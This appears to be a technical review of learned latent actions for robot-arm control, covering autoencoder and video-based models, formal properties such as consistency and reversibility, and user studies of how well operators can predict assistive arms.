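# Predicting and overseeing an agent that acts through learned latent actions

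## What a latent action is and what an overseer needs from it

A latent action is a learned vector or code that represents an action and must be decoded before it can be carried out. In many robots and some software agents, a person or a trained policy picks a point in a learned latent space, and a second learned function, the decoder, turns that point into an executable action. Some roboticists adopted this approach so that people with disabilities could steer a complicated arm with a simple joystick. Others wanted to train robots on video, which is plentiful but doesn't record the motor commands behind the motion. In both cases, someone may have to oversee the robot, which means predicting what it is about to do, stopping it when necessary and understanding what its choices mean. The decoder sits between the overseer and the robot's motion, and it can make oversight easier or harder.

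Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, describe a person eating dinner with the help of a robot arm. The arm has seven degrees of freedom (DoF), or independent ways to move, but the joystick has only two. The standard remedy is mode switching, in which a button changes which fixed axes the joystick controls. One mode slides the gripper across the table, another tilts it, and a third raises, lowers and twists it. Even without mistakes, a user who wants to cut a piece of tofu and stab it has to align the fork in the first mode, tilt it in the second, cut in the third, return to the second to straighten the fork, and return to the third to stab. A blog post from the Stanford group behind the work cites a study in which able-bodied users spent 20% of their time changing modes. Latent actions would remove the modes. Ideally, one joystick axis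 would run through a range of stabbing motions and the other through a range of cutting motions.

### Encoder, decoder and context

Some notation helps. The state s holds the positions of the arm's joints and, where the robot can sense them, the positions of objects such as the tofu. The action a is a list of seven numbers, typically one velocity per joint. The context c is whatever information the decoder receives besides the code; in the simplest version c is just s. The training data are recorded pairs (c, a), which a caregiver can produce by moving the arm through a task by hand. An encoder ψ takes such a pair and outputs a latent action z with only as many numbers as the joystick has axes, here two. The decoder φ goes the other way:

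a = φ(z, c)

After training, joystick control does not use the encoder. The user sets z by pushing the joystick, and the decoder outputs seven joint velocities. A latent learned by compressing a robot's own recorded actions is an action-encoded latent.

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder that engineers train together to reproduce the input. Its loss is the squared reconstruction error, ‖a − φ(z)‖² with z = ψ(c, a). Because z has only two numbers, training preserves the differences between demonstrated actions whose removal would increase the error most. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, minimises the same error with linear maps. The loss measures only how accurately the decoder reproduces joint velocities and has no term that concerns the user. An axis that corresponds to "cutting" is therefore a by-product, and Losey and colleagues warn that their latent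 actions do not always have a meaning anyone could name.

A conditional autoencoder also gives the context to the decoder, so the loss becomes ‖a − φ(z, c)‖². This is a small technical change, and Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, treat conditioning data as simply more inputs to the model. But it lets the same two latent numbers produce different actions in different states, so a downward push can pour when the gripper holds a glass and pick up food when it holds a fork. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, measured the effect on a simulated five-joint arm that followed a sine wave under a single latent number. The plain autoencoder's error was 98% of PCA's, so the nonlinear network had gained almost nothing. Adding the state as an input reduced the error to 1.4% of PCA's. In another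 simulated task, with two latent axes and circular motions, the axes of the plain model moved the hand in directions only 27 degrees apart on average, compared with 72 degrees for the conditional model and an ideal of 90. With conditioning, however, z alone no longer determines the action, so anyone who wants to know what a push will do has to know the context as well.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, replaces the single code with a small cloud. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws z at random from the cloud they describe. With context included, the loss is

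L = ‖a − φ(z, c)‖² + λ · KL[N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1)]

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here from a standard bell curve. For one latent dimension it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when the cloud is the standard bell curve and grows as the cloud drifts from the centre or shrinks towards a point. Reconstruction pushes the clouds apart so that the decoder can tell actions from one another, while the KL term makes them overlap. Where clouds overlap, the decoder does best by giving similar actions for neighbouring codes, so a slight tilt of the stick should not cut through the whole block of tofu. The KL term therefore encourages consistency, the property that the same latent action has a similar effect in nearby states, but cannot guarantee it. The weight λ sets how much the KL term counts relative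 to reconstruction. If λ is too large, the encoder can end up producing the same cloud for every action, a failure called posterior collapse, and z then carries no information. Losey and colleagues kept the weight below 1 in 2019 for this reason. On the sine wave, their conditional VAE's error was 3.7% of PCA's, compared with 1.4% without the KL term.

### Latent actions inferred from video

A video of someone opening a drawer shows the drawer and the hand but no joint velocities, so there is no recorded action a to compress. A latent action model (LAM) instead learns a code that explains the change between frames. An inverse model takes a frame s and a later frame s′ and infers the code, z = I(s, s′). A forward model then predicts s′ from only s and z. Engineers train the two together to reduce the prediction error. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, point out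 that this could fail if the inverse model copied the whole later frame into z and the forward model read it back out, so they made z too narrow to hold a frame. Both models already have s, so the most efficient use of z is to encode the difference between the frames, and in a predictable world the agent's own action is a very short description of that difference.

That last step is a hypothesis, which Schmidt and Jiang tested on recordings of expert play in 16 video games. The codes often fell into clusters that matched the true controller actions, although training had used no action labels. To build a playing agent, they trained a policy to predict z from the screen, then fitted a decoder from z to real actions. About 200 labelled transitions were enough for this agent to beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for four million steps.

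Games are an easier case because little on the screen moves without a reason. In a kitchen, camera shake and people walking past also change the picture. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) makes the general point that the prediction loss does not specify which cues should enter z. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, adds that a code like z is not by default a motor command, and that training a model only on observed events does not by itself teach it what would have happened under a different action.

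In *ELA*, a recent system of this type, Hsu and Stone (2026) argue that such latents are often too abstract for direct low-level control. They therefore train the latent action model, the policy and a small action decoder together, using only robot recordings with known actions to train the decoder. On ten long tabletop tasks, with action labels on 5 of the 50 demonstrations per task, the method raised one existing policy's success rate from 31% to 54% and another's from 19% to 59%. Hsu and Stone want latent codes that a policy can predict from images and a decoder can turn into accurate motion. Losey and colleagues started instead from what a person holding a joystick expects, so the two lines of work differ in aim as well as in data.

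Researchers use "latent action" for both kinds, which makes them easy to confuse. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the equations in *From Pixels to Tokens*. For video-inferred latents, the encoder's input is a pair of images and the training target is an image. For action-encoded latents, the input is a stretch of recorded robot actions and the target is that same stretch. They then used each kind to train vision-language-action (VLA) policies, large models that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. Video-inferred latents helped more with long tasks and unfamiliar scenes, and action-encoded latents helped more with complex motor coordination. Because the two kinds behave differently as training signals, a finding about how readable or controllable one is should be tested again before it is applied to the other.

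Within either family the code can be continuous, as a joystick requires, or discrete. A discrete code comes from vector quantisation, in which the model keeps a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors, and replaces each raw z with the nearest entry. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) writes both cases as z = Q(I(s, s′)), where Q either leaves its input unchanged or rounds it to the nearest codebook entry. Schmidt and Jiang chose a codebook because it forces the model to reuse the same few entries across many situations; otherwise one z can come to mean different actions in different states. *RotVLA* (2026) instead represents latent actions as continuous rotations, on the grounds that real motion is continuous and a small codebook cannot express enough of it. An overseer might prefer a codebook because its entries can be checked one by one, but many systems describe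 a single step with several entries, and four entries from a codebook of 16 already give 65,536 combinations.

### Who picks the code, and what it can reach

In the joystick system a person chooses z. In the video systems a learned policy does. Under shared autonomy, where the robot's action blends the person's command with the robot's own assistance, both have a hand in the outcome. Losey and colleagues write the blend as

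a = (1 − α) · φ(z, c) + α · aᵣ

where aᵣ is a motion towards the goals the robot considers likely and α runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot does). In this version the context also includes the robot's running estimate of which goal the person has in mind. The robot's guess therefore enters twice, once through the assistance and once through the decoding of the push itself.

Whoever chooses, a small code leaves most actions out of reach at any given moment. Fix the context and let the joystick roam over all its positions. Close to any one position the decoder behaves almost like a linear map,

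a ≈ a₀ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are two directions in the seven-dimensional space of joint velocities. Every push produces some mixture of the two. At least five independent directions remain that no push produces, so the reachable actions form at most a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space.

Counting inputs does not by itself settle the matter, because a curve can fill a square. But Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that the outputs of a neural network made of the usual layers lie in a countable collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than the input. The outputs therefore take up zero volume in any space with more dimensions than the input. The paper was about image generators, but a joystick decoder of this construction is the same sort of network when c is held fixed.

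This limits both the robot and the person. A seven-joint arm can usually move its elbow while keeping its hand still. If the demonstrations never included that motion, probably no joystick position produces it, and a user who sees the elbow drifting towards a lamp has no direct way to correct it. The robot's assistance, aᵣ, is constant for a fixed state and goal estimate, so it shifts the surface without adding a dimension to what the person can choose.

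This limit applies only at a single moment. The surface changes as the arm moves, and a sequence of pushes can reach places that no single push can, just as a car that cannot slide sideways can still park at the kerb. Losey and colleagues call a latent space controllable if some sequence of latent actions connects any two states in the demonstrations. The limit also depends on z having fewer dimensions than a single robot action. A latent inferred from video may have more, and then the argument does not bound the action. Even a surface of the right shape does not guarantee good behaviour, because some of its points may decode to motions far from anything in the training data.

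### Prediction, veto and interpretation

"Oversight" here covers at least three tasks. Prediction means saying, before the robot moves, what it will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured the equivalent for ordinary classifiers, called simulatability. People had to predict a model's output, including on edited inputs, and could not skip the hard cases. Veto means blocking a proposed action, which gives the overseer less control than redirecting the robot or taking over its controls. Interpretation means saying what a latent action stands for across the situations in which it occurs.

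A person can have any one of these without the others. After ten minutes of practice, a user may be able to predict that a push to the right from just above the plate dips the fork, without knowing what the axis represents or what the same push would do with a glass in the gripper. A bystander with a hand on the emergency stop can veto an arm's next move without being able to predict it. An engineer may reasonably interpret a code as pouring because it appears whenever a robot pours, but be unable to predict how far the cup will tilt this time, because the decoder's output also depends on the state.

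*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides experimental evidence for one such gap, between predicting a model and noticing its mistakes. In its preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's inner workings. People who saw a simple model in full were the best at guessing its output. Yet in the first experiment, people who saw the workings were less likely to correct the model's large errors on two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The likely cause was too much information, since the difference nearly disappeared when the experimenters flagged the odd cases. The size of the effect may not carry over to an operator overseeing a moving arm, since these were amateurs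 pricing apartments without time pressure. But an operator has to notice that something is wrong to use a veto well, and in this experiment being able to predict the model was not enough for that.

Latent actions could help an overseer because they offer fewer choices, and those choices fit the task. Two axes learned from meals leave a user less to coordinate than seven joints do, and they rule out many motions that are unsuitable for eating. The Stanford group credits its users' success at picking up marshmallows to the learned mapping, which kept the end of the arm in a useful flat region above the plate.

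The argument that latent actions hinder oversight starts from the fact that training determines what the code z means, and nobody writes that meaning down. In a conditional decoder, the meaning also changes with the state, and in one version it changes with the robot's estimate of the user's goal, which the user can't see. *LAMS* (2025), which proposes a different way to control such arms, cites a user study of learned latent actions that found "users were confused when the unsupervised robot learned unexpected behaviors".

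## Whether an operator can foresee what a command will do

Confusion of that kind arises when a user expects one motion from a push of the stick and the arm makes another. The gap between the two motions gives a way to define predictability. Let z be the push, which for now is also the latent action, let s be the positions of the joints, and let Ψ(s) be the position of the robot's hand. One control step after the push, the joints are at T(z, s). If the operator expected the hand to end up at x̂, the relative error of the forecast is

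e = ‖x̂ − Ψ(T(z, s))‖ / ‖x̂ − Ψ(s)‖

An error of 0 means that the hand went exactly where the operator expected. A hand that stays still gives an error of 1, and one that moves the expected distance in the opposite direction gives 2. The smaller e is, the more predictable the command is for a given person in a given state. Li, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, score joystick mappings with the same ratio, but their x̂ is where the user wants the hand to go.

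### Predictability, legibility and forward simulation

Roboticists already used "predictable" in a related sense. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is legible if someone who sees it begin can infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if someone who already knows the goal would have expected that path. If two bottles stand close together and a robot is reaching for the one on the right, moving its hand straight there is predictable, but for most of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. Swinging the hand wide to the right is more legible but less predictable.

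Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned predictability and legibility into scores. They assume that an onlooker expects efficient motion, so a path ξ with cost C[ξ], such as its length, has a predictability of exp(−C[ξ]). For legibility, the onlooker weighs the possible goals G by Bayes' rule, P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) · P(G), and a path scores higher if it makes the right goal probable early. They showed 432 people online videos of a moving dot, a human and a two-armed robot called HERB. Viewers identified the goal sooner and more reliably from the legible paths. The predictable paths matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the experimenters asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, each gave a different reason for the path they imagined. One expected the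 robot to move one joint at a time, and another thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Predictability depends on what each person believes about the particular machine, so a designer cannot determine it from the machine alone.

The person holding the joystick needs to infer a motion from a command. They chose the goal, so they don't need legible motion, which reveals the goal to an observer. Legibility matters more to a caregiver across the table or to a supervisor. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that planners usually produce short, efficient paths, and that a supervisor who does not know the goal may struggle to infer it from such a path while the robot is moving.

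Ease of use also differs from predictability. If a robot drove itself to the nearest marshmallow whichever way the user pushed, it would be very easy to use, but most pushes would have surprising effects. Mode switching is tedious, but the user can predict what a command will do within a mode because "right" always moves the hand along the same axis.

The closest established test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts what an agent will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees the agent's behaviour on one input and then predicts its behaviour on an altered one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used counterfactual simulation. Participants saw a language model's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, with and without the model's explanation.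 The instructions told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. A test of joystick users would also need this instruction, since people can easily confuse what the arm will do with what it should do.

In other experiments, people predicted the actions of agents or of other people. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's trajectory, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher with the paper's proposed explanations than with alternative explanations or none. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), 25 people watched twenty steps of another person's trajectory and predicted the next five actions. In a further study, participants did the same for scripted agents.

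In all these tests the agent decides what to do. When a policy picks its own latent actions, as in most systems with video-inferred latents, an observer has to predict both the code it will pick and the action the decoder will produce from it. A joystick user picks the code and so only has to predict the decoder's output. The formal work on predictable commands deals with this easier case and with action-encoded latents.

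### Formal stand-ins for a person's expectations

Measuring e requires a person, so designers look for properties of the mapping that they can check without one. In 2019 Losey and colleagues listed controllability, consistency and scalability. In 2021 Losey and colleagues added a fourth property, conditioning, at the top of the list.

Conditioning is the decoder's dependence on context, already written as a = φ(z, c). Controllability, the ability to get from any demonstrated state to any other, requires a sequence of pushes z₁, …, z_K in which each step follows

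sₖ = T(zₖ, sₖ₋₁)

Consistency becomes a condition on pairs of nearby states:

d(T(z, s₁), T(z, s₂)) < ε whenever ‖s₁ − s₂‖ < δ, for some ε, δ > 0

The distance d depends on the task. It might compare the hand's tilt for pouring and the hand's position for reaching. Scalability means that larger pushes cause larger motions, in the sense that ‖T(z, s) − s‖ → ∞ as ‖z‖ → ∞.

Consistency is the property that most helps an operator foresee what a command will do. If the same push had an unrelated effect in every state, the mapping could still be controllable, but nobody could learn it. The formal conditions are weaker than the ideas they are meant to capture. An arm with limited speed always satisfies the consistency condition for some large enough ε, and the scalability condition concerns pushes that grow without limit, although a joystick has a limited range. Losey and colleagues state that consistency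 and scalability together make the decoder Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, but the formulas alone do not guarantee this. If the hand moved by the square root of the push in every state, both conditions would hold, yet the response would be infinitely steep at the centre of the stick, where people make their finest corrections.

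Li and colleagues began with what users expect of any controller and wrote down three expectations about the hand:

- Proportional: α · ‖Ψ(T(z, s)) − Ψ(s)‖ = ‖Ψ(T(αz, s)) − Ψ(s)‖, so half a push moves the hand half as far.
- Reversible: if s₂ = T(z, s₁), then s₁ = T(−z, s₂), so the opposite push undoes a mistake.
- Consistent: the distance that the hand moves under a given push changes by less than any chosen ε between two states that are close enough together.

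This version of consistency rules out sudden jumps, but read literally it compares only the distance the hand moves, not the direction. Li and colleagues derive stricter loss terms from the three expectations, which compare both. In the proportionality loss, α ranges from −1 to 1, so training also favours mappings in which opposite pushes have opposite effects in the same state, and no push (α = 0) causes no motion.

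These losses train an alignment model, a small network z = f(u, s) that translates the physical push u into a latent action for the decoder, which stays unchanged. To collect labels, the robot makes a motion and asks the user which push they would have used for it, the reverse of forward simulation. Labelling takes the user time, so Li and colleagues tested in simulation how well the model could learn from a few labels. A simulated user labelled 10 motions of a seven-joint arm, and the robot recorded 1,000 more without labels. For the hardest task, reaching for a bottle and pouring from it, the numbers were 20 and 2,000. The three expectations apply to unlabelled motions too, and adding any one of them made the model perform about twice as well as training on the labels alone. With all three, the error came close to that of a model trained on 1,000 labelled motions and remained the lowest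 when the simulated user gave noisy labels.

The simulated user, though, always wanted each joystick axis to control one direction or one rotation, which is the kind of regular preference that the three expectations describe. A person with less regular preferences would probably gain less. Li and colleagues also tried correcting the joystick input with the single transformation that best fitted the labels across all states. Its error was much higher than that of the learned models, because a fixed transformation does not correct a mapping that changes from state to state.

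### The cost of depending on the state

That shift results from conditioning on the state, and simulations by Losey and colleagues give some idea of its size. In their sine-wave task, the simulated arm travelled between 1,000 random pairs of points on the wave. The hand missed its target by 0.05 units on average with a conditional autoencoder and by 0.94 with a plain one. To test consistency and scalability together, they applied the same range of pushes in 25 states and fitted one straight line to the relation between push and hand movement. PCA, which ignores the state, came closest to a line (R² = 0.99), and the conditional autoencoder was furthest from one (R² = 0.94). Conditioning reduced the miss almost twentyfold and made the controls slightly less regular. That is a good trade-off, but this arm had one latent number and followed one curve, and in a kitchen the meaning of a push can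 change in many more ways.

To predict what a command will do, the operator has to track everything the decoder depends on. The decoder receives the elbow's angle, for example, but few operators will notice that the elbow is ten degrees lower than last time, even though they can see the arm. It may also receive the positions of objects and, in some systems, the robot's estimate of the operator's goal. Mode switching is easier to track because the operator only has to remember the current mode, which doesn't change unless they press the button.

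Even if the decoder ignored the state, the same push could move the hand in different directions. PCA converts a push into the same joint velocities in every state, but the direction the hand moves depends on how the arm is bent. Whether a push seems consistent also depends on how the user describes it. In the simulated task with circular motions, one latent axis would ideally move the hand round the circle and the other would move it in or out. A user who thinks of the first axis as "further round" would predict its effect well everywhere, but one who thinks of it as "right" would be wrong on the far side of the circle, where the same push moves the hand left.

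### Linear maps that change with the state

Przystupa, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2023), in *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators*, keep the dependence on the state but restrict its form:

a = H(s)z

A neural network takes the state and outputs a matrix H with seven rows and two columns, and the robot multiplies the push by H to get the joint velocities. The first column lists the joint velocities for a full push to the right, the second lists those for a full push up, and every other push produces a mixture of the two. H varies from state to state, but within any one state, half a push gives half the velocity, the opposite push gives the opposite velocity, and a diagonal push gives the sum of the velocities for its two parts.

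The columns could still be nearly parallel. On a two-joint arm, columns of (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) would make "right" and "up" move the joints in almost the same way. Przystupa and colleagues therefore use the Gram–Schmidt procedure to make the columns perpendicular and give each a length of one. A push of a given size then produces the same overall joint speed in every state. "Right" and "up" now produce perpendicular joint velocities, but the hand may not move in perpendicular directions.

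Undoing a push exactly would require H to be the same at both ends of the motion. Przystupa and colleagues prove a weaker property, soft reversibility: the opposite push brings the robot closer to where it started. Suppose that one step adds H(s)z to the joint positions. Then

s₁ = s₀ + H(s₀)z

s₂ = s₁ − H(s₁)z = s₀ + [H(s₀) − H(s₁)]z

The robot misses its starting point by the change in H multiplied by the push z. If H changes by at most L per unit of movement, the miss is at most L‖z‖ times the distance between s₀ and s₁. Soft reversibility therefore holds whenever L‖z‖ is less than 1. The theorem assumes that L is at most 1, which the training procedure enforces, and that ‖z‖ is less than 1.

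Linearity enters this proof only where H(s₁)(−z) becomes −H(s₁)z. Any decoder that is an odd function of the push, φ(−z, s) = −φ(z, s), permits the same step:

s₂ = s₀ + φ(z, s₀) − φ(z, s₁)

So an odd decoder is enough, as long as its output for a given push changes by less than the robot has moved. Przystupa, Gidel and colleagues (2024) observed this and tested nonlinear decoders of that kind in *Investigating the Benefits of Nonlinear Action Maps in Data-Driven Teleoperation*.

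Suppose, for example, that pressing "right" moves the hand 1 cm in a plane, the map then rotates by an angle t, and the user presses "left". The second motion is also 1 cm long but points t degrees away from true left, so the hand ends up 2·sin(t/2) cm from its starting point. At 10 degrees that is 0.17 cm, which a user might not notice. At 60 degrees it is 1 cm, so the correction brings the hand no closer to its starting point and soft reversibility fails. Beyond 60 degrees, pressing "left" moves the hand farther from its starting point.

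A user may also be able to undo a movement without being able to foresee it. If the map turns steadily by 10 degrees for every centimetre the hand travels, each short push is easy to undo. But if the user holds the stick to the right, the hand moves round a circle 36 cm in circumference, and after 18 cm "right" moves it left.

### Retracing a longer path

Controllers update the map many times a second (40 in the robot experiments by Przystupa and colleagues), so the map seldom turns far within one step. In the limit of continuous updating, a user can return the robot exactly to its starting point if the decoder is odd and varies smoothly with the state, as Przystupa and colleagues prove in the later paper. The user repeats the pushes in reverse order with opposite signs, and at each point on the return path the decoder outputs the opposite of the velocity it gave there on the way out.

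Holding "right" for a second and then "left" for a second meets this condition, but following "right, up" with "left, down" does not, because moves must be undone in reverse order when the map depends on the state. The proof also assumes that the state consists of joint positions, which the return path restores. If the gripper has since closed on a cup and the decoder responds to that, the map will have changed even though the joints are back where they started, and a faster controller won't remove the miss from the rotation example.

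With a finite time step ν, the miss is at most νM(e^(Lτ) − 1), where M is the top speed, L limits how quickly the decoder's output varies with the state, and τ is the time spent on the outward path. At 40 updates a second, with a top speed of 0.5 radians per second and L = 1 per second, the bound is 0.08 radians (less than five degrees) after two seconds. After ten seconds it is 275 radians, which is too large to be useful. In simulation, these decoders generally missed by far less than the bounds allow.

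Two experiments tested reversal more directly. On a Kinova arm, Przystupa and colleagues applied a push in a random direction for one second, stopped, and then applied the opposite push for one second. They repeated this from 10 starting positions with 10 trained models of each learned type. Soft reversibility held for the linear maps even after the Gram–Schmidt step, which the proof does not cover. In a simulated reaching task, they trained conditional autoencoders with various combinations of the losses from Li and colleagues, to give them the best chance of doing well. A simulated user chose the best of 4,096 random pushes at each step. Some of the autoencoders reached the target about as well as the linear maps, but the linear maps were better at getting back. One likely reason is that a loss term encourages reversibility only in the states that training samples, while the linear form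 makes opposite pushes produce opposite responses in every state. No person can compare thousands of pushes at each step, so the result shows what the mappings allow but not how well people can use them.

### Motion with the joystick released

Oddness also keeps the arm still when the user lets go, because setting z = 0 in φ(−z, s) = −φ(z, s) forces φ(0, s) to be 0. An ordinary neural network can move the arm even when z is 0, because the state and the constants added at each layer, known as biases, still affect its output. The reconstruction loss penalises this movement only if the demonstrations include pauses and the encoder happens to represent them as zero. Przystupa and colleagues saw conditional autoencoders move their robot's arm without any input.

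If the arm moves while the stick is at rest, the operator's forecast is wrong in the simplest case, and opposite commands no longer cancel. When the decoder adds a drift b to every step, "right" followed by "left" leaves the robot 2b from its starting point, even if nothing else about the map has changed. The straight-line test that Losey and colleagues used may not reveal the drift, because a line can fit well without passing through zero. A designer can add a dead zone, in which the controller commands zero velocity when the push is very small. The arm then stays still when the stick is at rest, but the drift starts abruptly once the stick leaves the dead zone. The linear map avoids the problem because H(s) times zero is zero. The network that computes H can still contain biases, since they affect only the entries of H.

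### Whether a nonlinear response helps

A linear map cannot represent every response to a push, so a more flexible odd decoder might reproduce the demonstrations better without losing reversibility. Przystupa and colleagues built one by removing the biases from the layers that process the push and using odd activation functions. They also tried an ordinary decoder with extra loss terms that penalise motion at zero input and any failure of z and −z to produce opposite effects. With these terms, opposite pushes usually produced motion in opposite directions, but the sizes differed slightly. This difference adds a term to the bound on the miss, and faster updating does not remove that term.

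The built-in version brought little gain in accuracy. Its squared error was 18% lower than the linear map's on pouring demonstrations and 31% higher on moving a bottle to a shelf. Przystupa and colleagues then compared each nonlinear decoder with its own linear approximation while increasing the size of the push. The two stayed close over the range of pushes they planned to give human users. Near the centre of the stick, any smooth decoder follows the linear approximation a ≈ a₀ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂, where a₀ is now the motion at zero input. Oddness removes a₀ and leaves a linear map that depends on the state. It also rules out squared terms, so the lowest-order nonlinear term is cubic, and at half a push it has an eighth of its full-push value.

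An operator of such a robot could therefore treat the controls in any one state as linear and rarely be far wrong. It is harder to foresee how that linear response changes as the arm moves. Oddness also does not determine which way a push to the right moves the hand, because a map that sends the hand left on every such push is still odd and reversible. Either the user has to learn the directions by practice, or the robot has to learn them by asking.

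## What user studies found when people drove robots through latent actions

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at Stanford, Virginia Tech and the University of Alberta had people control real robot arms through latent actions. Most of the experiments had 10 to 15 participants, mainly non-disabled young adults. All the experiments used action-encoded latents, so the results may not hold for latents inferred from video. In most cases people finished sooner with latent actions than with the standard controls, but the Alberta group found that a conditional autoencoder did worse than mode switching.

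### Reaching for marshmallows and making a pie

In the first experiment, which Losey and colleagues reported in 2019, ten people used a conditional VAE and a two-axis joystick to move a fork above whichever of three marshmallows they had chosen. After practising for up to five minutes, they did five trials each and reached the right marshmallow in 44 of the 50. The researchers compared them with 24 other people from an existing dataset, HARMONIC, who had done the same task with mode switching and various amounts of help from the robot. The latent-action group succeeded more often, even though the robot gave them no help. They also finished sooner, pushed the joystick less and moved the arm a shorter distance than HARMONIC users with the most effective level of help.

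That comparison is weaker than it looks. The two groups contained different people, who were not randomly assigned. The statistical test implies 160 independent observations, but there were only 34 people, so it must have treated each trial as if it came from a new person, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The decoder had also learned from HARMONIC's own demonstrations, which kept the fork in a region above the plate, so a misjudged push would seldom have moved the fork far off course.

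The second experiment had a better design because the same eleven people used both sets of controls. They made a simplified apple pie by having the arm pour eggs and flour into a bowl, add an apple, put away the containers and stir. The standard controls used two joysticks to move the robot's hand and a button to switch between shifting the hand and turning it. The latent-action controls used one joystick and no button, with a decoder trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. People finished the recipe sooner with latent actions and used the joystick less, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

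The researchers' preparation contributed to these good results. They rotated the latent axes by hand so that, for example, moving the joystick up and down tilted and straightened a glass. Participants could also consult a sheet that labelled the joystick's directions.

In the survey, participants rated latent actions as taking less effort and producing more natural motion. Their ratings of consistency did not differ significantly between the controls, and they had no clear preference. Consistency was the survey measure closest to predictability, so the results do not support the idea that latent actions felt more predictable, though a survey of eleven people could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants wrote that they enjoyed the greater freedom of the standard controls. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while trying to pour flour and could not steer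 it back. Losey and colleagues report that the latent actions became erratic when the arm was in positions the demonstrations had not included.

### Adding the robot's own assistance

The next experiment, from Losey and colleagues' 2021 article, tested latent actions together with shared autonomy. Ten Stanford students cut, stabbed and scooped tofu, and then stabbed a marshmallow, scooped it through icing and dipped it in rice. Each student did this with direct control of the robot's hand and with latent actions, both with and without assistance. The decoder learned from 20 minutes of demonstrations. When latent actions were combined with assistance, it also received the robot's estimate of which plate the user was aiming for.

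Students finished fastest with latent actions and assistance together. They also had the least idle time, meaning time when they were not touching the joystick. Idle time is an ambiguous measure because users may stop to think when they don't know what a push will do, but they may also let go because the robot is doing well and the assistance can keep the arm moving without them.

Assistance also kept the fork closer to the plates with either kind of control. The researchers measured the distance to the closest plate, regardless of which plate the student wanted, but they treat it as accuracy in reaching the intended goal. The assistance pulls the arm towards likely plates, so it would reduce that distance even if it sometimes picked the wrong plate.

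In the dessert task, students using direct control with assistance held the fork in a stabbing position throughout, even when they should have been scooping. When they used latent actions with assistance, the fork changed its angle for the icing. Losey and colleagues conclude that latent actions help people make precise movements. That may be right, but the decoder had learned from demonstrations of scooping at that plate, so it could have produced much of the change in angle. Students would then have got the right motion without necessarily having foreseen it.

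The same article describes a case study with two men who need help eating, a 28-year-old who had used assistive arms for three years and a 42-year-old who had used them for two. Because of the pandemic, they drove the Stanford robot from home, with a virtual joystick and video from two cameras. Each man took over five minutes to make the dessert with controls like the ones he normally used, and under two minutes with latent actions and assistance. One said he wasn't sure at first what the joystick directions meant, but that after a minute or two the controls were "really, really intuitive".

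The size of the improvement is impressive because these experienced users were working against their own habits. But nobody tested them with latent actions alone or with assistance alone, so most of the improvement could have come from the assistance. Video delay and poor depth perception may also have slowed users more with the standard controls, because those required more separate corrections.

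### Asking people which way to push

In the experiments described so far, every user had to adapt to the same joystick directions. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested their alignment model, which adapts the directions to the user instead, with ten volunteers. Before each task, the volunteers said which joystick push they would prefer for some sample motions: 7 for steering round an obstacle, 10 for pouring into two bowls, and 30 for a longer task that combined reaching and pouring. They then did each task with the unaligned controls, with a model trained only on their answers, and with a model trained on their answers plus the three expectations about proportion, reversal and consistency.

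The third version was best on every measure: time, length of the arm's path, and the share of time people spent undoing their own movements. People also clearly preferred it. Undoing is a more direct sign of surprise than the time taken, because someone who gets the expected motion has less reason to reverse it. It isn't a pure measure of surprise, because the obstacle task required a clockwise circuit followed by an anticlockwise one, so people had to change direction even if nothing surprised them. That requirement was the same for all three versions, so it cannot explain why the third did better.

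With unaligned controls, people mostly pushed the joystick up, down, left or right, while with the best alignment they used the full range of directions. They may have avoided diagonal pushes with the unaligned controls because they were unsure what those pushes would do.

The model trained on answers alone had a worse problem, because some people could not finish the obstacle task with it. No push moved the hand in the direction they wanted. Seven answers were too few for a neural network to generalise from, so the controls left out a necessary motion even though the model had learned from the user's own preferences.

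### Decoders that take objects into account

A decoder can use information about nearby objects as well as the arm's joints. In *Learning Visually Guided Latent Actions for Assistive Teleoperation*, Karamcheti, Zhai and colleagues (2021) added an object detector that gave the decoder the identity and position of each object on the table. Each object had its own task. For example, a tin might need to be pushed in one direction and a Rubik's cube in another. The user controlled the motion with a single latent number. In their user study, this system had a significantly higher success rate than the other control methods, and participants rated it as more natural and intuitive. The user needs to know what the detector has recognised, because if it mistakes the tin for the cube, the user's usual input may produce the wrong motion.

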